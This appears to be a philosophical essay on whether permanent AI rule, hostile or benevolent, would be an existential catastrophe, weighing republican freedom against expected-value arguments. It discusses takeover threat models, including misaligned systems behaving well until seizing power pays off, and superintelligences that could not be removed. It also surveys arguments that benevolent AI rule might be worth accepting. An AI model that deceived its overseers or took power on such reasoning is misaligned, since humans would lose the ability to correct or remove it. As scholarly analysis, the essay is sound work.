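The last step needs the most support, which often comes from the idea that value is fragile. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes this as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes the stronger claim that a future that does not reliably inherit human values would contain almost nothing of worth.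 For example, an AI system whose makers left boredom out of its values might repeat one experience forever, and one whose makers left out consciousness might fill the world with activity that nobody experiences.

If Yudkowsky is right, hostile AI rule would destroy nearly all of the future's value, and benevolent AI rule might too, since a ruler could be benevolent in almost every respect and still leave something out. But the danger comes from optimising very hard for a flawed set of values. A ruler that kept the peace, provided for people and otherwise let them live as they liked would leave much of the future to human choices. Human values also differ, so if small differences in values lead to very different futures, most human rulers would also lose much of the future's value.

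### Successors with good lives

So far the argument has counted only human interests. If the lives of AI successors count too, as they do for Greaves, even hostile AI rule might not be a catastrophe overall. For example, if ten billion humans lived badly under it while a trillion AI minds lived well, someone who added up everyone's welfare could consider that a good future.

MacAskill also argues that anyone who calls AI takeover bad in the long run must judge that a civilisation built by AI systems would be worse than a human one. The common argument for preventing extinction, that some civilisation is better than none, does not explain why takeover would be bad, because the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. He suspects most readers will judge that civilisation to be worse. But he sees no good reason to make that judgement while refusing to judge whether lasting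 American or Chinese dominance would be better, since both judgements compare possible civilisations.

Some people think it is prejudiced to assume that human values should win. In an essay on "otherness" and control, Carlsmith discusses the economist Robin Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI risk treat AI systems as alien and want too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of the accusation implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

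Humans could also lose power to AI systems by constitutional means. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that gives digital beings full rights, including the vote. Digital populations grow faster, so these beings soon hold most of the votes and come to control most of how society is run. If human values are especially important, almost everything worthwhile might be lost. Otherwise, the change might resemble any other shift in an electorate, except that the former majority would have no realistic prospect of regaining power.

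Nobody can yet rely on the successors having good lives. Carlsmith says people have very little idea how to identify which AI systems deserve moral concern, or what kind they deserve. Someone unsure whether AI systems can have welfare should give some weight to the possibility of good AI lives when estimating the expected value of hostile AI rule, but should also consider that the systems might feel nothing or might suffer.

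### A ruler that makes the future safer

Even if only humans count, losing self-government could raise the expected value of the future by making other catastrophes less likely. The global authority that Bostrom considers might do this, since it would have no rivals to beat in an arms race and could stop others from building dangerous weapons. Carlsmith's report gives this some indirect support. He is pessimistic about international coordination and expects less responsible developers to use risky AI systems and pressure others to do the same.

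Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-governing humanity has a 30 per cent chance of extinction and a future worth 100 if it survives. The expected value is 70. If an AI ruler that could never be removed cut the chance of extinction to 5 per cent, the future under it would have to be worth only about 74 to match that, because 0.95 × 74 is roughly 70. Someone who thought a future without self-government was a fifth less valuable, and so worth 80, should prefer the AI ruler.

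This argument favours an authority without rivals, but people could still have the power to remove it. If humans could create a world government strong enough to prevent catastrophes and still replace its leaders, they could have that safety without giving up self-government. The case for an irremovable ruler depends on the further claim that a removable one would be too weak, or that some faction would remove it to restart an arms race.

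*Convergence and Compromise*, another essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons on both sides. When many groups with different values hold power, one may threaten to create something another hates, such as mass cruelty to animals, and may sometimes carry out the threat. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones, spending 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst such threats would make the whole future worse than nothing. A single ruler might prevent this. But they also think the best hope for a very good future is for people with different moral views to trade and compromise. When few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right moral view.

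Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that makes the future much better an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves defines it as an event that raises the expected value of humanity's future by an amount comparable to or greater than its entire existing expected value. Possible past examples include the origin of life and the industrial revolution, and one of her possible future examples is "friendly" advanced AI. On this view, benevolent AI rule could be an existential eucatastrophe even if it ended human self-government.

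On a simple model that Greaves also describes, a successful and permanent ban on AI government could be an existential catastrophe, even though it protected self-government. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the future is worth 90 if humanity comes under benevolent AI rule and 20 if it does not, and that the chance of such rule is 30 per cent. The expected value is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41. If benevolent AI rule arrives, the value rises by 49, which makes it a eucatastrophe. If a ban or anything else rules it out, the value falls by 21, or 51 per cent, which just counts as an existential catastrophe at an alpha of 0.5. Greaves notes that one might not want to call a mere failure to do something an event, but a ban would be one. Anyone who finds this result absurd has reason to doubt either the numbers or the idea that self-government matters mainly for what it secures.

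### How well humans would do

The value of what humanity would lose depends on how well humans would govern themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that by default humans would probably fall far short of the best they could achieve. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, roughly what would happen if things went exceptionally well, has a value of 1. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". They ask how many of the futures humanity might reach would be mostly great if people did not deliberately aim at the best outcome.

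One of their examples is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and abundance and can do almost anything that does not harm others. The description does not mention who governs, so it could apply to benevolent AI rule as well as to a human democracy. This society might still have lost most of the value it could have had, and its inhabitants might not notice anything wrong. For instance, it might be tiny compared with what was possible, or treat digital minds as property.

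The paper uses a toy model to show how a single flaw could matter so much. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. A different number of factors would change them, and in reality the factors may be linked, since a society wise enough to get one right might well get others right.

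The authors admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. If they are right, a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful, though they do not say that anyone should take such a gamble. The value of a common-sense utopia also depends on the moral theory. In one of their illustrations, it is worth 0.8 if possible value has an upper limit and 0.0001 if it does not. Someone who accepts the first figure could consider benevolent AI rule close to ideal, while someone who accepts the second would think it had missed almost all the value that was possible.

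Humans might do better than this if they aimed at the best outcome and succeeded. Allowing for that possibility, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible future. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100, an 80 per cent chance of survival and a value of 10 if humanity survives give an expected value of 8. If AI rule were worth 5, losing self-government would reduce expected value by 37.5 per cent, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe even at an alpha of 0.5. If AI rule were worth 20, losing self-government would be a eucatastrophe. It is therefore harder to class humanity's loss of power as existential if one expects humans to do badly.

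This low estimate does not mean that AI systems would do better. Any ruler would find it hard to hit a narrow target, and an AI system that simply preserved the values people hold today might miss it too. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if the systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. Some readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably manage this with enough reflection, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it.

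### Human takeover and AI takeover

Humanity might also lose self-government to a few of its own members. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a note he describes as rough, Davidson (2025) compares this with an AI takeover. He suggests that future AI systems will on average live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Humans fall far short of those standards, and he considers the AI models available when he wrote much nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than people. One reason for doubt, mentioned in the newsletter version of the note, is that developers will train future systems much more on economically useful tasks and proportionately less on being helpful, honest and harmless, which could make them less nice.

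However, as Davidson recognises, a human or AI system that takes over is unlikely to be typical, so comparing randomly chosen ones is not the right comparison. If an AI system took over, its developers would probably have tried and failed to align it, and it might have alien values. If a human took over, that person would probably have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy.

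A contributor on a forum page for *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* adds that people know much less about what values AI systems will have than about what values humans have. This uncertainty can make an AI ruler worse than a human one even if AI systems are better on average. Suppose a human's character is equally likely to score 3, 4 or 5, and an AI system's 0, 5 or 10. The AI system averages 5 and the human 4, but if only those with the lowest score would seize power, the AI ruler would score 0 and the human ruler 3. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the note recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also points out that the title is hedged with "might".

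The evidence is too limited to say whether an AI takeover or an AI-backed human dictatorship would be worse. It mostly concerns how AI models behave when they have little power, and what humans have done with great power but without superintelligence. On this view, though, a dictatorship is no better merely because its rulers are human. If they are cruel and the AI systems would have been kind, the human takeover is the worse catastrophe.

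### Whether anyone could know

The main objection is that nobody could verify beforehand that an irremovable ruler would be benevolent. Good behaviour is weak evidence, because a system with bad aims may have reason to behave well. Carlsmith points out that misaligned systems with long-term goals might keep behaving well long after people start using them, until seizing power is worth the risk. A sincere ruler could also be wrong about what is good for people, and its subjects might be unable to tell. On this view, nobody could ever safely choose benevolent AI rule, even if it may be harmless in a thought experiment.

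Someone who judges by outcomes can reply that the expected value already includes this uncertainty. Suppose that self-government is worth 60, a benevolent AI ruler 90 and a ruler that only seemed benevolent 5. If the ruler has an even chance of being benevolent, the expected value of handing over power is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 5 = 47.5. Handing over power would be a mistake, but people would lose only 21 per cent of the expected value. They would lose more than half only if the chance of benevolence were below about 29 per cent, and they would gain only if it were above about 65 per cent. At 10 per cent, the handover would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, judged on the evidence beforehand, even if the ruler later turned out to be benevolent. One could then call the benevolent rule a eucatastrophe, as Greaves does when people unexpectedly escape from a dictatorship.

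This answers the objection as an argument about how to classify benevolent AI rule. The objection still has force as practical advice, because nobody has a reliable way to show that the chance of benevolence is above 65 per cent, or whatever the right threshold is. Human governments often turn out badly too, but people who can replace their government do not have to choose correctly the first time. The same reasoning favours revocable delegation, which could provide most of the benefits of a good AI ruler and let people dismiss a bad one. It would be the worse choice only if keeping the power to revoke had major drawbacks, for example if people were likely to dismiss a good ruler by mistake or rival states could exploit the interruption.

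## The view that losing self-government is a catastrophe in itself

People who judge rulers by their results oppose an irremovable AI ruler mainly because it might rule badly. Others would oppose it even if they knew it would rule well. They hold that a ruler nobody can remove makes its subjects unfree, however kindly it treats them, and that permanent unfreedom for all of humanity is bad enough to rank with extinction. A well-developed theory supports the claim about unfreedom, but the comparison with extinction has much less support.

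### Freedom as non-domination

The theory comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and has nothing to do with any modern party. The Romans contrasted the slave, who depended on a master's will, with the free person, who did not. A slave with a lenient master might do as he liked nearly all the time, but only because the master let him. Pettit, the leading defender of the modern version of this idea, restates it in *Domination and Subordination* (2026).

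Sparrow takes his definition of domination from Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference affects certain choices that are open to the other.

Interference includes more than force. On Pettit's account, someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. An AI system that controlled what people read could therefore interfere in their choices without giving orders.

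"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, and a power can be unchecked even if no one ever uses it. In Pettit's example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics lets the worker speak, but the worker still depends on the employer's permission. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, quotes his image of open doors. A free person needs open doors and no doorkeeper who could shut them with little difficulty or penalty.

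The third condition excludes trivial cases. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house and making contracts.

Governments interfere in such choices all the time, and republicans, who do not want to abolish government, rely on contestation to keep this interference from being arbitrary. In the passages Sparrow quotes, Pettit says a decision need not be arbitrary if people can contest it more or less effectively when it does not fit their interests or ideas. He also requires that they be able to do this in public and that any group be able to challenge any policy.

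Pettit's explanation of "arbitrary" has changed in a way that affects the argument about AI. In 1997, he called interference arbitrary if nothing forced it to track the interests of the people affected, as they judged those interests. By 2012, in a passage quoted in *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), the test was whether the person subject to the interference controlled it. An AI system that was forced to serve people's interests as they saw them might pass the earlier test, but it would fail the later one if they had no control over it.

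Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection from one another when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He does not require absolute protection, since social norms may be enough to stop a rich neighbour from misusing some of his power. The test depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, because a timid person may fear someone who has no power over him, and someone under another's power may not know it. Voters under nominal self-government might live under such power for generations without knowing it.

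The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit discusses, explains the objection to being ruled differently. He thinks the more important wrong is subordination, or standing beneath someone in a social hierarchy. Only natural persons can subordinate one another in this sense, so an AI ruler could not make anyone its inferior. A human dictatorship backed by AI would therefore be objectionable in a way that benevolent AI rule would not. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, but finds subordination the more obvious complaint. Anyone who agrees with him has some reason to doubt that an argument modelled on masters and slaves applies with full force to AI rulers.

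### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to the "Friendly AI problem", the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence goes on caring about human interests. He argues that solving it would not save human freedom. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are free only if no one has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices, even if it was friendly and chose not to.
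3. People could not check it, because they could not overthrow it.
4. So people living with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.
5. This would be disastrous, and it gives people a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

Sparrow considers a superintelligence that acts as an executive, asking people what they want and carrying it out. He replies that power must be "hostage to reason" in two ways. A government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it when they are not convinced, if necessary by overthrowing it. An executive that does what people ask but cannot be overthrown fails the second requirement. Sparrow's conclusion therefore holds only if a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit it. He takes that claim from the literature on superintelligence, and describes it as an article of faith there.

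Designers might try to build a system that could never want to harm people. Sparrow argues that even a guarantee that the system will never act against human interests would not make people free, because it still could if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were unable to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that a system with a fixed idea of human interests might drift away from what people want. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. It is probably the least secure part of his argument, because it means little to say that a system could harm people if it wanted to when it is incapable of wanting to.

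Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing superintelligence with existing institutions. Legislators can hold an independent central bank to account because they and their advisers understand enough of what it does to judge whether it is meeting its inflation target. When an institution dominates people, republicans normally recommend reforming it. Rost argues that there is nothing to reform if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, and that nobody has yet worked out what contesting a far more capable ruler would involve.

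One might object that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail under a theory built for human democracies. Rost replies that the framework is not rigged, because some existing institutions do better under it than others. That shows the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass. If the gap in ability is enough for domination, step 4 follows almost by definition, and the real dispute is over how bad this kind of unfreedom would be (step 5).

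Sparrow objects partly to the effects of losing self-government. People would have reason to pander to the system, as pets do to their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying how it might react. A benevolent ruler could reduce these harms. But Sparrow's deeper point is that people who live at another's mercy have the status of slaves, even if they are never afraid.

He calls the result disastrous but doesn't define existential risk. He also allows that people might, in some circumstances, do well to accept being an AI's pets, although the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". So he treats freedom as extremely valuable but accepts that its loss could be outweighed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also qualifies its claim, describing an AI takeover as plausibly an ethical catastrophe, especially if it disenfranchises all humans.

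### Krook on autonomy

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, calls the loss of autonomy an existential risk, a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. People let it make more and more of their decisions because it decides better than they do, until insisting on their own choices would only make their lives worse. In one of his examples, a self-driving car refuses to take someone to a best friend's birthday party because rain has made the roads dangerous.

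Krook calls the loss of autonomy "existential" because people without it would become something lesser, more like slaves than free persons. They could no longer decide what to value or what kind of people to be. To support this, he discusses the claim by defenders of slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh, that enslaved people were happy and well provided for. Krook answers with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

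This is a good answer to Fitzhugh because it shows that he had his facts wrong, but it doesn't show that autonomy matters apart from happiness. If captives can never be truly happy, slavery is bad for their welfare, and someone who cares only about welfare can agree that it is terrible. To show that autonomy matters in its own right, Krook would need a slave who is truly happy but whose condition is still terrible, and he denies that such a person can exist. For the same reason, he would have to say that benevolent AI rule, in which people are mostly content, could not exist as described.

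His other main example separates autonomy from welfare more clearly. From 2008 to 2021, the singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship, a legal arrangement that gave her father control over her money, her work and whether she could marry. In 2021, she told a judge that she just wanted her life back. Krook thinks an AI that made everyone's decisions would feel like this, even if it decided well. But as he notes, Spears was touring the world and performing complicated shows at the time, so part of the outrage was that she did not seem to need a guardian. That makes her case weaker evidence about a guardian whose judgement is far better. A court also had the authority to end the conservatorship, and did so in 2021.

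These examples concern control over private life, which is different from self-government. A benevolent AI ruler could write the laws and still let people choose their own jobs and spouses, and people who let software pick their partners could still vote their government out. Krook's reasons apply most directly to an AI that decides everything. Extending them to an AI that only governs requires Pettit's point that a ruler who could take over people's private choices at any time already has power over those choices.

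Krook also argues that people lose skills they stop using. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports, and it cannot show whether workers would recover the skill with practice. Krook first calls the decline irrevocable but later says only that people might need a long time to relearn. If they could relearn, the loss of skill would not in itself be existential on most definitions.

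The view also seems to imply that the billions of people who have lived as slaves or serfs or under tyrants had lives of little value, which is wrong. Krook could reply that permanent AI rule would be an existential loss because it would end the prospect of freedom, which the descendants of serfs still had. That is a better argument, but Krook would still need to explain why losing that prospect outweighs everything else in the lives of people born under AI rule.

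### Luck's reply to Sparrow

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. He first asks whether Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God would interfere only for good reasons, but people would not control the interference. They could not overthrow God and could hardly look God in the eye as equals. So if Sparrow is right, people should want there to be no God.

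The comparison also bears on hardwired friendliness. Sparrow wonders whether a system that could not form certain desires would be an agent. Luck points out that a perfectly good God could not form immoral desires, yet believers usually regard God as an agent. He adds that Pettit once remarked that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described, though this may have been a figure of speech.

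People who want God to exist can escape the conclusion by rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free. Luck defends this rejection by comparing two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps develop technologies that transform humanity, but people become decadent and fearful despite the AI's efforts. They decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that has, or might soon have, a superintelligence. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops the attack. Luck concludes that the second future, in which the AI dominates humanity, is better, although it is worse for humanity's interests as people then see them.

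His more ordinary example is parenthood. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents cannot give children adequate care and intimacy without some unchecked power over them. Parents should therefore raise children in the least dominating way they can, but they cannot avoid domination entirely.

Luck calls the resulting ideal "optimal" freedom, in which people are as free as they can be while leaving room for a ruler that interferes only when it is right to. Preventing harm does not always justify interference. Stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette would be worth the loss of freedom, but stopping a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly would not. Luck claims that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of ruler, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad. He is not particularly confident that it would be that kind of ruler,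 and he does not claim that it would be good overall.

### What Sparrow's side can answer

A republican could accept that a God with unchecked power would be bad for human freedom. The comparison is also imperfect, because people can decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. Another difference is that Swinburne's God is good by nature, while a superintelligence would be good only if its makers had succeeded in making it so. This second difference does not help defend the claim that benevolence is irrelevant to domination, but it explains why someone might welcome God and still refuse to build a powerful AI.

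The story about the aliens shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters. If humanity was set on destroying everyone else and kept control of its AI, nothing would stop it, and a republican who insists on human control has to accept this. But stopping it would only require an AI that can prevent attacks on other civilisations, not one that rules over all human affairs. And the better of two futures may still be a catastrophe. An AI restraining a corrupted humanity for ever could be better than humanity killing everyone else, but far worse than humanity governing itself decently.

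The parallel with parents fails for permanent rule because children grow up. A good parent prepares them to manage without a guardian, and meanwhile relatives, teachers and courts can step in. Adults can already manage their own lives, if imperfectly. Luck concedes that adults differ from children in ways that may make benevolent domination permissible only for children, and he declines to argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself. An AI that behaved like a good parent would try to make its own power unnecessary, which is at odds with irremovable rule.

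The AI would also have to decide how much freedom is optimal, since a human veto would remove the domination. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, object that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. People who did not understand it would have little basis for judging whether it was interfering for the right reasons.

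Sparrow and Luck disagree less than they seem to. Sparrow admits that some benefits might justify giving up freedom, and Luck says that any interference must be worth the freedom it takes away. They disagree about how much benefit would justify a loss of freedom, and neither tries to specify the amount.

### Consent to irrevocable rule

Suppose people chose benevolent AI rule in a fair referendum, knowing they could never reverse the decision. One might think nobody had taken their freedom away.

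People do bind themselves for good reasons. *Digital Domination* cites Pettit's example of an alcoholic who may be grateful to someone for locking up the drink. If he asked for this and can have the key back next week, he is still in charge. He is no longer in charge if the other person keeps the key for ever and may lock any other door in the house, even though he agreed to it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares three ways of basing a state's legitimacy on the will and argues that only the one that requires control protects individuals from domination. Agreeing once, however sincerely, does not give people control afterwards.

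John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we usually respect a person's voluntary choices out of respect for his liberty, but this choice gives up all his future liberty, so the principle of freedom cannot support it. The same reasoning applies to a vote to give up self-government for ever, since the vote relies on people's authority to govern themselves in order to abolish that authority. But even if an appeal to freedom cannot justify such a choice, something else might, such as the need to avoid near-certain extinction.

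A person who sells himself into slavery, as in Mill's example, gives up only his own freedom, but humanity cannot act as a single person. If nine out of ten of the world's roughly eight billion people voted for AI rule, about 800 million people would come under it against their will. Within a century or so, hardly anyone living under it would have voted, so the voters would be giving up their descendants' freedom more than their own.

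Everyone is born under institutions chosen by people now dead, but later generations can usually amend a constitution or overthrow a regime. Irrevocable rule would take this away. A stronger reply is that refusing AI rule can also bind later generations. If people reject a ruler that would have kept the peace and a war then destroys civilisation, later generations have no say in that either. Their claims therefore do not rule out every irreversible choice, but they count strongly against one when a reversible arrangement would serve nearly as well.

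Later generations might also be glad of the choice, but their gladness would be weak evidence because the ruler could have shaped their education and everything they knew about the alternatives. It also would not count as consent unless they could refuse.

Humanity might never hold such a vote. Rost describes how legislatures, impressed by an AI system's results in one area, could give it control of another, and then another. Each decision would be lawful and democratic, but nobody would have voted for the overall transfer of power.

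Revocable delegation avoids most of these objections. Rost sets out one version, in which the system has authority only in a specified area, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and they must periodically reauthorise it. Each generation could then decide for itself. The Roman dictatorship worked on a similar principle, with a six-month limit. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Unlike a superintelligence, however, a Roman dictator was only a man, living among people who could hold him to account.

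As Rost stresses, a legal power to override the system is therefore not enough if people cannot use it in practice. If Sparrow is right that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit it, nobody can delegate power to one and keep the ability to take it back. Apparent delegation would be benevolent AI rule by a system that had so far chosen to obey. Rost is more open to the possibility of human control, suggesting that several systems might check one another, or that people might confine a system to areas where they can judge its results.

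### How much self-government would have to matter

The dispute is over *w*, the share of a good future's value that depends on self-government. If *w* is 0.2, a future without self-government but otherwise the same is worth 20 per cent less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity is certain to get a good self-governing future worth 200, and that extinction is worth 0. If self-government accounts for a share *w* of that future's value, benevolent AI rule that preserves everything else is worth 200 × (1 − *w*), a loss of 200*w*. At an alpha of 0.5, this is an existential catastrophe only if the loss exceeds 100, so *w* must be greater than 0.5.

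Now suppose that humanity has only an even chance of the good future and otherwise gets nothing. The expected value beforehand is 100, so an existential catastrophe at the same alpha must leave less than 50. Benevolent AI rule leaves 200 × (1 − *w*), which is less than 50 only if *w* is greater than 0.75. If *w* is below 0.5, benevolent AI rule raises the expected value, because the safety it brings is worth more than the freedom it takes away.

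More generally, if *p* is the chance that a self-governing humanity gets the good future, *w* must exceed 1 − (1 − alpha) × *p*. The table gives some results.

| Chance of the good future under self-government | AI rule lowers expected value if *w* is above | Existential at alpha 0.5 if *w* is above | Existential at alpha 0.9 if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
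| 10 per cent | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The worse humanity's own prospects are, the more self-government must matter for its loss to count as existential. These figures favour AI rule because they are based on the assumption that the ruler is certain to be benevolent and to deliver everything except self-government.

A gamble shows how demanding the thresholds are. Someone who sets *w* at 0.75 values life under benevolent AI rule at 50. They should be indifferent between that life for everyone and a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of a good self-governing future and a 75 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone with a higher *w* should prefer the gamble. Many people who dislike the idea of an AI ruler would presumably refuse it, which suggests that their *w* is lower than their language implies.

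People may also be unsure how much self-government matters. Someone who thinks *w* has a one in four chance of being 0.9 and a three in four chance of being 0.1 has an average *w* of 0.3. That average is too low for the loss of self-government to count as an existential catastrophe in any row of the table, but this person could still treat the loss as an existential risk by following Bostrom's advice about uncertain values.

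### Refusing to weigh freedom

Some defenders of the view will reject the whole calculation. Krook claims that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, which rules out any *w* that enough comfort or safety could outweigh. Defenders can support this refusal in several ways.

One objection is that *w* treats self-government as a part of a good future that could be removed without affecting the rest, when a society's laws and achievements may be valuable largely because its members made them. If so, losing self-government would also reduce the value of much else, and a person could arrive at a very high *w* without thinking that voting is worth more than health or friendship. This is more a reason to choose a high figure than to refuse to choose one.

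A more radical defence is that domination wrongs people, and that benefits cannot cancel this wrong, just as improving a person's health would not excuse enslaving them. Moreover, whoever decides that humanity's freedom is worth trading for safety decides for billions of others, and so exercises the kind of power that republicans object to.

The expected-value definition of existential catastrophe compares amounts of value, so people who refuse to make such comparisons cannot use it to show that losing self-government is an existential catastrophe. They need a different definition, perhaps one that counts any permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. They would then have to say how much control humanity must lose for the loss to count, since non-domination comes in degrees, according to Pettit, whom Luck quotes.

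Defenders of this view also face hard choices about risk. Extinction ends self-government too, so if nothing can compensate for losing it, benevolent AI rule is no better than extinction in the respect that takes priority over all others. A strict defender could use comfort and survival to break the tie, but would still have to accept a very high chance of extinction to preserve a tiny chance of self-government. Taken literally, the position also forbids any use of AI that makes the permanent loss of self-government even slightly more likely, whatever diseases it might cure. Few people would accept this, and Sparrow does not, since he allows that some benefits might be great enough.

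A more moderate position is that no one may impose irrevocable rule on other people, even to bring about a better future. One can hold this position without ranking comfort against freedom, and it implies that a company or government would act wrongly if it installed a benevolent AI ruler without asking anyone. But this is a claim about what people are permitted to do, and it does not follow that the resulting world would have lost most of its value.

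## The view that it is a grave harm but not an existential one

Someone can think that permanent AI rule would be wrong, and worth a great deal of effort to prevent, without classing it with extinction. One argument for this view is that extinction differs in kind from anything people live through, so "existential" should refer only to extinction. Another is that futures vary in value by degrees, and losing self-government might destroy a large part of the value of humanity's future but not most of it.

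The arguments give different answers about hostile AI rule. If AI systems kept a few million people alive in misery forever, someone who reserves the word "existential" for extinction would have to deny that this was an existential catastrophe. Someone who relies on the argument from degree could call it one, and would withhold the term only in milder cases such as benevolent AI rule.

### Parfit's two wars

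Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite.

His reason is that the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion. With a population of eight billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million. Killing those 80 million as well would raise the death toll by only about 1 per cent, but it would prevent the birth of all their descendants. At 100 million births a year for a million years, that comes to 100 trillion people.

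If extinction is so bad because of the lives it prevents, AI rule looks like a much smaller loss. Under benevolent AI rule, the 100 trillion people would still be born and live in comfort, and even under an AI-backed dictatorship many of them might have lives worth living.

But the smaller war is the lesser disaster only because humanity could recover from it. If the 80 million survivors and all their descendants had to live by subsistence farming forever, much of what Parfit cared about would be lost too. For people who care less about the sum of happiness, he adds that extinction would end progress in science and art and towards a just world community. People who could never again decide how to live together would also lose much of their part in that progress, however many of them there were. Parfit's comparison is therefore a good reason to consider extinction worse than any disaster people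 can recover from, but a much weaker reason to consider it worse than a permanent one.

There is also disagreement about how bad extinction would be. Greaves explains that if the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, it follows quite naturally that early extinction would be enormously bad. It is less clear what follows from "person-affecting" views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Someone with such a view might regret the deaths that extinction involves but not the absence of trillions of future people, and might consider a tyranny lasting many generations worse than a painless extinction.

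### What sets extinction apart

Extinction might also justify a category of its own because it is certain to be permanent, people can identify it without agreeing on values, and it fits the ordinary meaning of "existential".

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that because "extinction is forever", developers should proceed slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 per cent per century. By contrast, political orders that looked permanent have often collapsed, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. The claim that AI rule would be permanent is a forecast about centuries of politics and technology, and it could easily be wrong.

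Extinction is permanent, whereas people might be able to end AI rule. This difference matters much only if they would have a substantial chance of doing so. In Greaves's case of a dictatorship that people have a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing, nearly as much expected value is lost as if they had no chance.

The second feature is more useful in practice. People who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree on whether any humans are alive. Rival governments might sign a treaty against ending the human race, but they would find it much harder to agree on which permanent political order to avoid, since each may hope for one of its own. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible advantage is that it could be used in scientific discussions that discourage explicit value judgements.

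Greaves is not persuaded that this favours a descriptive definition. Scientists could study particular events, such as an AI system locking in a regime, in fairly neutral terms and leave it to others to judge how bad the events would be. People with different values will also disagree whichever definition they use. With a descriptive definition, they agree about which events count and argue about how bad those events are. With an evaluative one, they agree about how bad an event must be to count and argue about which events qualify, so she sees no clear advantage in either.

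Outcomes other than extinction can also be described neutrally. "No group of humans can replace whoever governs them" needs some tidying up, but it doesn't mention value either. People who choose extinction as the defining event do so because they think it picks out the cases that matter most, and a republican might choose a different event for the same kind of reason. Extinction is also sometimes hard to identify, since people disagree about whether AI successors would count as part of "humanity".

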